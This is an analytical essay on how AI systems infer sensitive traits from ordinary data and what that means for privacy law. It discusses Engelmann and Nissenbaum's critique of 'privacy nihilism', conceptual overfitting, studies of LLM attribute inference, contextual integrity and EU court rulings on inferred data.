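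The Act also forbids systems that categorise people by their biometric data, such as their facial features, to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including in law enforcement. It also exempts categorisation that is only an ancillary part of another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on a product. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

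The bans don't match public opinion in the surveys. In the 2022 study, about half of the responses on emotional expression favoured the inference and less than a quarter opposed it, yet the Act bans emotion inference at work. Neither ban mentions intelligence or trustworthiness, though participants in all four countries tended to oppose inferring them. An employer who inferred these traits from applicants' photographs would be using a high-risk system, but not necessarily a banned one.

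## Inferring traits from unrelated data, and what follows for privacy law

The AI Act's bans follow a common pattern in privacy law, in which lawmakers list the facts they consider sensitive and restrict what organisations may do with them. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives extra protection to data on health, ethnicity, political opinions, religion and sex life, among other things. Canada, China and several American states have similar lists.

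Such a list does little good if organisations can infer the same facts from data that aren't on it. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum oppose an extreme version of this argument. It holds that AI can infer any fact about a person from any data about that person, so sorting data into sensitive and ordinary protects nobody and the law should stop doing it. They call the claim about AI the *everything-from-everything thesis*, and they call giving up data categories because one accepts that thesis *privacy nihilism*.

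### Who is a privacy nihilist?

Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite the legal scholars Paul Ohm, Scott Peppet and Daniel Solove when they describe the nihilist view, though they don't call any particular scholar a nihilist. The boldest wording, "every fact about an individual reveals every other fact about that individual", comes from Ohm and Peppet's chapter "What If Everything Reveals Everything?" in *Big Data Is Not a Monolith*, edited by Sugimoto, Ekbia and Mattioli (2016).

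Ohm's other work doesn't look nihilistic. In 2011 he suggested that the law might have to regulate inferences themselves. Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011) replied that people and businesses make inferences about one another every day. Ohm then surveyed dozens of laws to develop a test for what makes information sensitive, according to an abstract posted by the privacy blogger Dissent (2014). That effort suggests he had not given up on the categories. In a 2021 review for Jotwell, he still wanted to protect people from harmful inferences, but admitted that only a thin line separates them from legitimate inquiry.

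In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) calls the sensitive data approach a "dead end". The categories are arbitrary (China's list includes location, but the GDPR's doesn't) and their borders are blurry. Ordinary data can also easily serve as proxies for sensitive data. Many laws therefore protect any data that give rise to sensitive inferences, but then nearly all personal data could count as sensitive, and most organisations are breaking the law. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring the data.

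Solove's proposal does abandon the categories of sensitive data, partly because of inference. But he says that *most* ordinary data give rise to sensitive inferences, not that all data reveal everything, and his complaints that the categories are arbitrary and their borders blurry would hold even if AI could infer nothing. "Nihilism" also suggests resignation, whereas a law based on harm could restrict companies more than the present one does. The narrower disagreement is over whether regulators should consider the type of data at all. Solove thinks they can learn nothing useful from the data alone. Engelmann and Nissenbaum agree that data type is not enough, but want to keep it as one factor among several.

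### Conceptual overfitting

Engelmann and Nissenbaum dispute the premise that AI can infer anything from anything. They argue that many of the most striking demonstrations depend on *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complex construct to fit data that represent it poorly or are irrelevant to it, because this makes a model easier to build. Ordinary overfitting is a statistical fault in which a model matches the quirks of its training data and then fails on new data, whereas a conceptually overfitted model can still perform well on new data.

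The problem starts with data collection, where Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare developers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. To infer political orientation, for example, developers gather likes, friend counts and whatever else they can get from social media users who state their party, train a model on these data, and apply it to users who don't. No one has to explain what political orientation is, or why the number of friends a person has should bear on it. People who state their politics may also differ from those who don't, so testing the model on the first group can overstate its accuracy on the second.

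Beginners may learn this approach from introductory courses. In *Visions of a Discipline* (2024), Engelmann and three co-authors analysed 20 of the most watched introductory AI courses on YouTube. Engelmann and Nissenbaum report that most of the courses overemphasised large datasets and neglected data quality.

Developers also need a ground truth. A company that wants software to infer race from photographs may pay an annotation firm, whose workers choose from a fixed list of categories. The workers often disagree, since race isn't visible the way a tennis ball is. The firm monitors them for consistency, retrains them, and usually settles disagreements by majority vote. If three of five workers choose "Hispanic" and two choose "White", the model is trained on the label "Hispanic", with no record of the disagreement.

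Other projects take their labels from questionnaires. For *Instagram Photos Reveal Predictive Markers of Depression* (2017), Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire and share their Instagram photos, then trained a model to tell the depressed participants from the healthy ones. The photos of depressed participants tended to be bluer, greyer and darker. Engelmann and Nissenbaum object that clinicians use such questionnaires only to support a diagnosis, alongside interviews, medical history and physical examinations. A model that links questionnaire scores to colours omits this other evidence.

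They make Reece and Danforth's study sound cruder than it was. It also used the number of faces in a photo and the response the photo got from other users, and the pattern held in photos that depressed participants had posted before they were first diagnosed. But with only 166 participants, the study gives little support to the hope of early screening.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Its developers trained it largely on the Protein Data Bank, to which more than 50,000 structural biologists have contributed since 1971. Those biologists already had a theory of what a protein's structure is and ways to measure it in a laboratory, so researchers can check AlphaFold's predictions against measurements. For political orientation or depression, the best available check is often another questionnaire.

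This matters most at evaluation, where developers treat a high accuracy score as proof that a model works, although the score only measures agreement with the labels. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask how high a score is high enough, and admit they don't know. They also point out that somebody has to choose a cut-off. If a model gives a person an 80% probability of having some trait, a cut-off of 79% assigns the trait but one of 81% doesn't. The required accuracy affects whether to use the model at all, while the cut-off affects what to conclude about a particular person.

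### What the 72% figure measures

As an example of a doubtful score, Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention a model that predicts from facial morphology, with 72% accuracy, whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican. They cite a 2024 paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues, but the figure comes from Kosinski's earlier paper, *Facial Recognition Technology Can Expose Political Orientation from Naturalistic Facial Images* (2021).

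In that study, Kosinski used profile pictures of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site. Given one liberal and one conservative, the model correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges and 50% for guessing. Choosing between two people is easier than classifying one. If the model's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of the same width, 72% accuracy on pairs corresponds to classifying about 66% of individuals correctly in an evenly split population. The model could also draw on more than the shape of the face, since people choose their own profile pictures, expressions and camera angles.

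For the 2024 paper, the researchers dealt with that problem by photographing 591 people with neutral expressions in a laboratory. After adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity, they found a weak correlation of 0.22 between the model's predictions and participants' political views. Human raters did about as well, at 0.21. The correct figures therefore suit Engelmann and Nissenbaum's argument better than the figure they used, although the correlation isn't zero.

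### From phone to footsteps to feelings

Sometimes the data are so remote from the construct that a model infers something else first. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this *proxy hopping*. Their example is a 2016 study by Andreas Olsen and Jim Torresen, who used a phone's accelerometer, which registers movement, to detect emotions. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* describes a model that infers from the sensor data that the phone's owner is walking, and then infers an emotion from how they walk. Each step needs its own ground truth, which participants provided by recording themselves walking and filling in a questionnaire about their feelings.

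Errors can add up across steps. Suppose the first step is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, and their errors are independent. Both steps are then right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%, of cases. (The match with Kosinski's figure is a coincidence.) If the errors tend to fall on the same people, such as those with a limp, both steps are right more often, but never in more than 80% of cases, the rate of the weaker step.

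Developers can measure how accurate the final answer is by testing the whole chain directly. Multiplying the accuracies of the steps isn't enough, because a model can misread the movement and still guess the emotion correctly. The more lasting problem is that someone who sees only the output, "anxious", can't tell that the system made two guesses to produce it.

### Good enough to act on

An insurer only needs to infer a few valuable facts somewhat better than chance, and it doesn't need to understand why the inference works. American insurers commonly use credit scores to set premiums, assuming that people who manage money well also drive carefully. If the correlation holds, insurers profit even when credit scores represent careful driving poorly.

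The main weakness in the case against privacy nihilism is that conceptual overfitting explains why a prediction may be fragile or mean less than its makers think, but doesn't show that the prediction fails. Even if companies can't infer everything from everything, privacy law still has a serious problem if they can infer *many* sensitive facts well enough to act on.

There is good evidence that automated systems can infer traits from unrelated data. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), which Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used Facebook likes to tell gay men from straight men in 88% of pairs and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

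Language models have since made this kind of inference much easier, because nobody has to collect labelled data or train a model for each trait. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, describes an example from Staab and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2024). GPT-4 read a Reddit user's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Across 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including age, income and location, GPT-4's first guess matched the study's label about 85% of the time. The researchers had made the labels by reading the profiles, so the score partly measures whether the model draws the same conclusions as a careful reader, though the model is far faster and cheaper. The score also covers only people whose posts give something away.

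Two more recent studies suggest that people can't easily protect themselves by watching what they write. In *Beyond PII* (2025), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer from short texts and did little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent an inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could match pseudonymous accounts to the right person. Someone who learns the name behind an account can then look up much else about that person. In the best result, the models found 68% of the matches with 90% of their answers correct, while the best older method found almost none. Some of the people tested had openly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links, so more guarded users may be harder to find.

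These inferences can rest on relevant evidence rather than unrelated data. A writer's mention of a hook turn, for example, is evidence that they live in Melbourne. Language models do best where the text bears on the fact in question, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum's argument would lead us to expect. But this means that the inferences most dangerous to privacy are often well founded, and those can't be challenged as conceptual overfitting.

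False inferences do harm too. An employer might screen 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom have depression, with software that correctly classifies 80% of people with depression and 80% of people without it. The software would flag 40 applicants who have depression and 190 who don't. If the employer rejected everyone flagged, more than four in five of those rejected would lose their chance at the job because of a false inference. Yet depression is over three times as common among the flagged applicants as among all applicants, so a ruthless employer might still find the software worth using. Correcting the errors would help the 190 but wouldn't protect the 40 whose depression was correctly inferred.

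Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that AI's inferences still pose "unprecedented challenges" to privacy regulation, especially where the law relies only on the type of data. They say that reclassifying particular data as private is only a stopgap, because further inferences will make the new classifications outdated.

### Contextual integrity

Their remedy is *contextual integrity*, Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the appropriate flow of information. Each area of life, such as healthcare or education, has its own purposes and its own norms about who may learn what. Judging a flow requires specifying five things: whom the information is about (the subject), who sends it, who receives it, the type of data, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information is shared, such as consent, confidentiality or a warrant.

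In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's records and uses them to predict who has heart trouble.

| Parameter | Diagnosis at a clinic | Insurer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | App user |
| Sender | Patient | Fitness company |
| Recipient | Doctor | Medical insurer |
| Data type | Heart disease | Heart disease, inferred from weight, habits and step counts |
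| Transmission principle | Medical confidentiality | Purchase of the company's data |

Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold data doesn't extend to what someone makes from it. Farmers may buy ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, but that doesn't entitle them to build a bomb with it. The insurer could argue that users freely gave the app their weight and step counts, and that it merely did some calculations. But the prediction is information about heart disease, so the insurer has to justify learning that information from this sender and on these terms.

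Breaking an established norm can be justified, so Nissenbaum would next weigh the interests of everyone affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of healthcare. The insurer might price its policies more accurately. But people who fear such predictions may avoid doctors or hide their habits from them, which harms their own health and other people's. If the app had instead sent its prediction to the user's own doctor, with the user's agreement, the verdict would probably be different, but a rule based on data type alone would treat both cases the same way.

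The theory is hard to apply to some inferences, however. If the fitness company makes the prediction itself, no information passes to anyone new, though Nissenbaum holds that the norms for information about heart disease still apply. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses information. Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" in 2019, but the 2025 chapter still lists five parameters. Nissenbaum also admits that raw sensor signals and mouse clicks, the kind of data proxy hopping starts from, have no meaning for people until someone interprets them, so no norms apply to them.

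Others doubt that courts could apply the theory. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, expects the theory to favour companies because it leaves much open to argument and companies can afford better lawyers. When a practice is new, for example, a judge has to find an older one to compare it with. The app's users would compare the insurer's prediction to a diagnosis, and the insurer would compare it to the health questions on an application form. Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better.

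*Countering Privacy Nihilism* does little to answer such worries. Engelmann and Nissenbaum point to HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which specifies who may receive health information and what recipients may do with it, but say they don't have room for the detail a fuller account would need. They don't say which inferences a law should forbid, who should set norms where none exist, or what a regulator should do about an inference that flows appropriately but rests on poor evidence. By contrast, Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences states what a company would have to prove.

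### Inferred data in EU law

European judges have kept the GDPR's categories of sensitive data and extended them to cover inferences. In 2022 the European Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests online, including a partner's name. The GDPR doesn't list names as sensitive data, but the court ruled that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce sexual orientation from it.

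In 2023, in a case about Meta's tracking of visits to other websites, the court added that the GDPR's restrictions apply whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company sought it. An employer who wrongly labels an applicant as depressed therefore can't avoid these restrictions by showing that the label is wrong. In 2024 the court held that an online order for medicine sold only in pharmacies is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and may be for somebody else.

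The court thus extends the protection for a sensitive fact to the ordinary data that reveal it. Solove warns about this expansion, which has no obvious limit. A partner's name and an order for medicine are strong clues, but the three rulings set no minimum strength for an inference. If the blueness of a photograph counts as a clue to depression, then every photo album would contain health data.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum's argument could help judges here. A judge who accepted the everything-from-everything thesis would have to treat all data as sensitive. A judge who instead asked how well the data support the inference could decline to treat the photo album as sensitive, but still treat the label "depressed" as health data once a company had attached it to someone.

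The European Commission considered a simpler limit in a leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The draft would have reserved the extra protection for data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. The Commission dropped this from the version it published in November 2025, which would instead add an exception for AI developers who try to keep sensitive data out of their systems but find some left over. They could keep this data if removing it would take disproportionate effort, provided they stop the system from using it to produce outputs or disclosing it to others. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the exception. It is written for data that a developer can find and isolate, but a model that infers someone's illness from their shopping may contain no such data.
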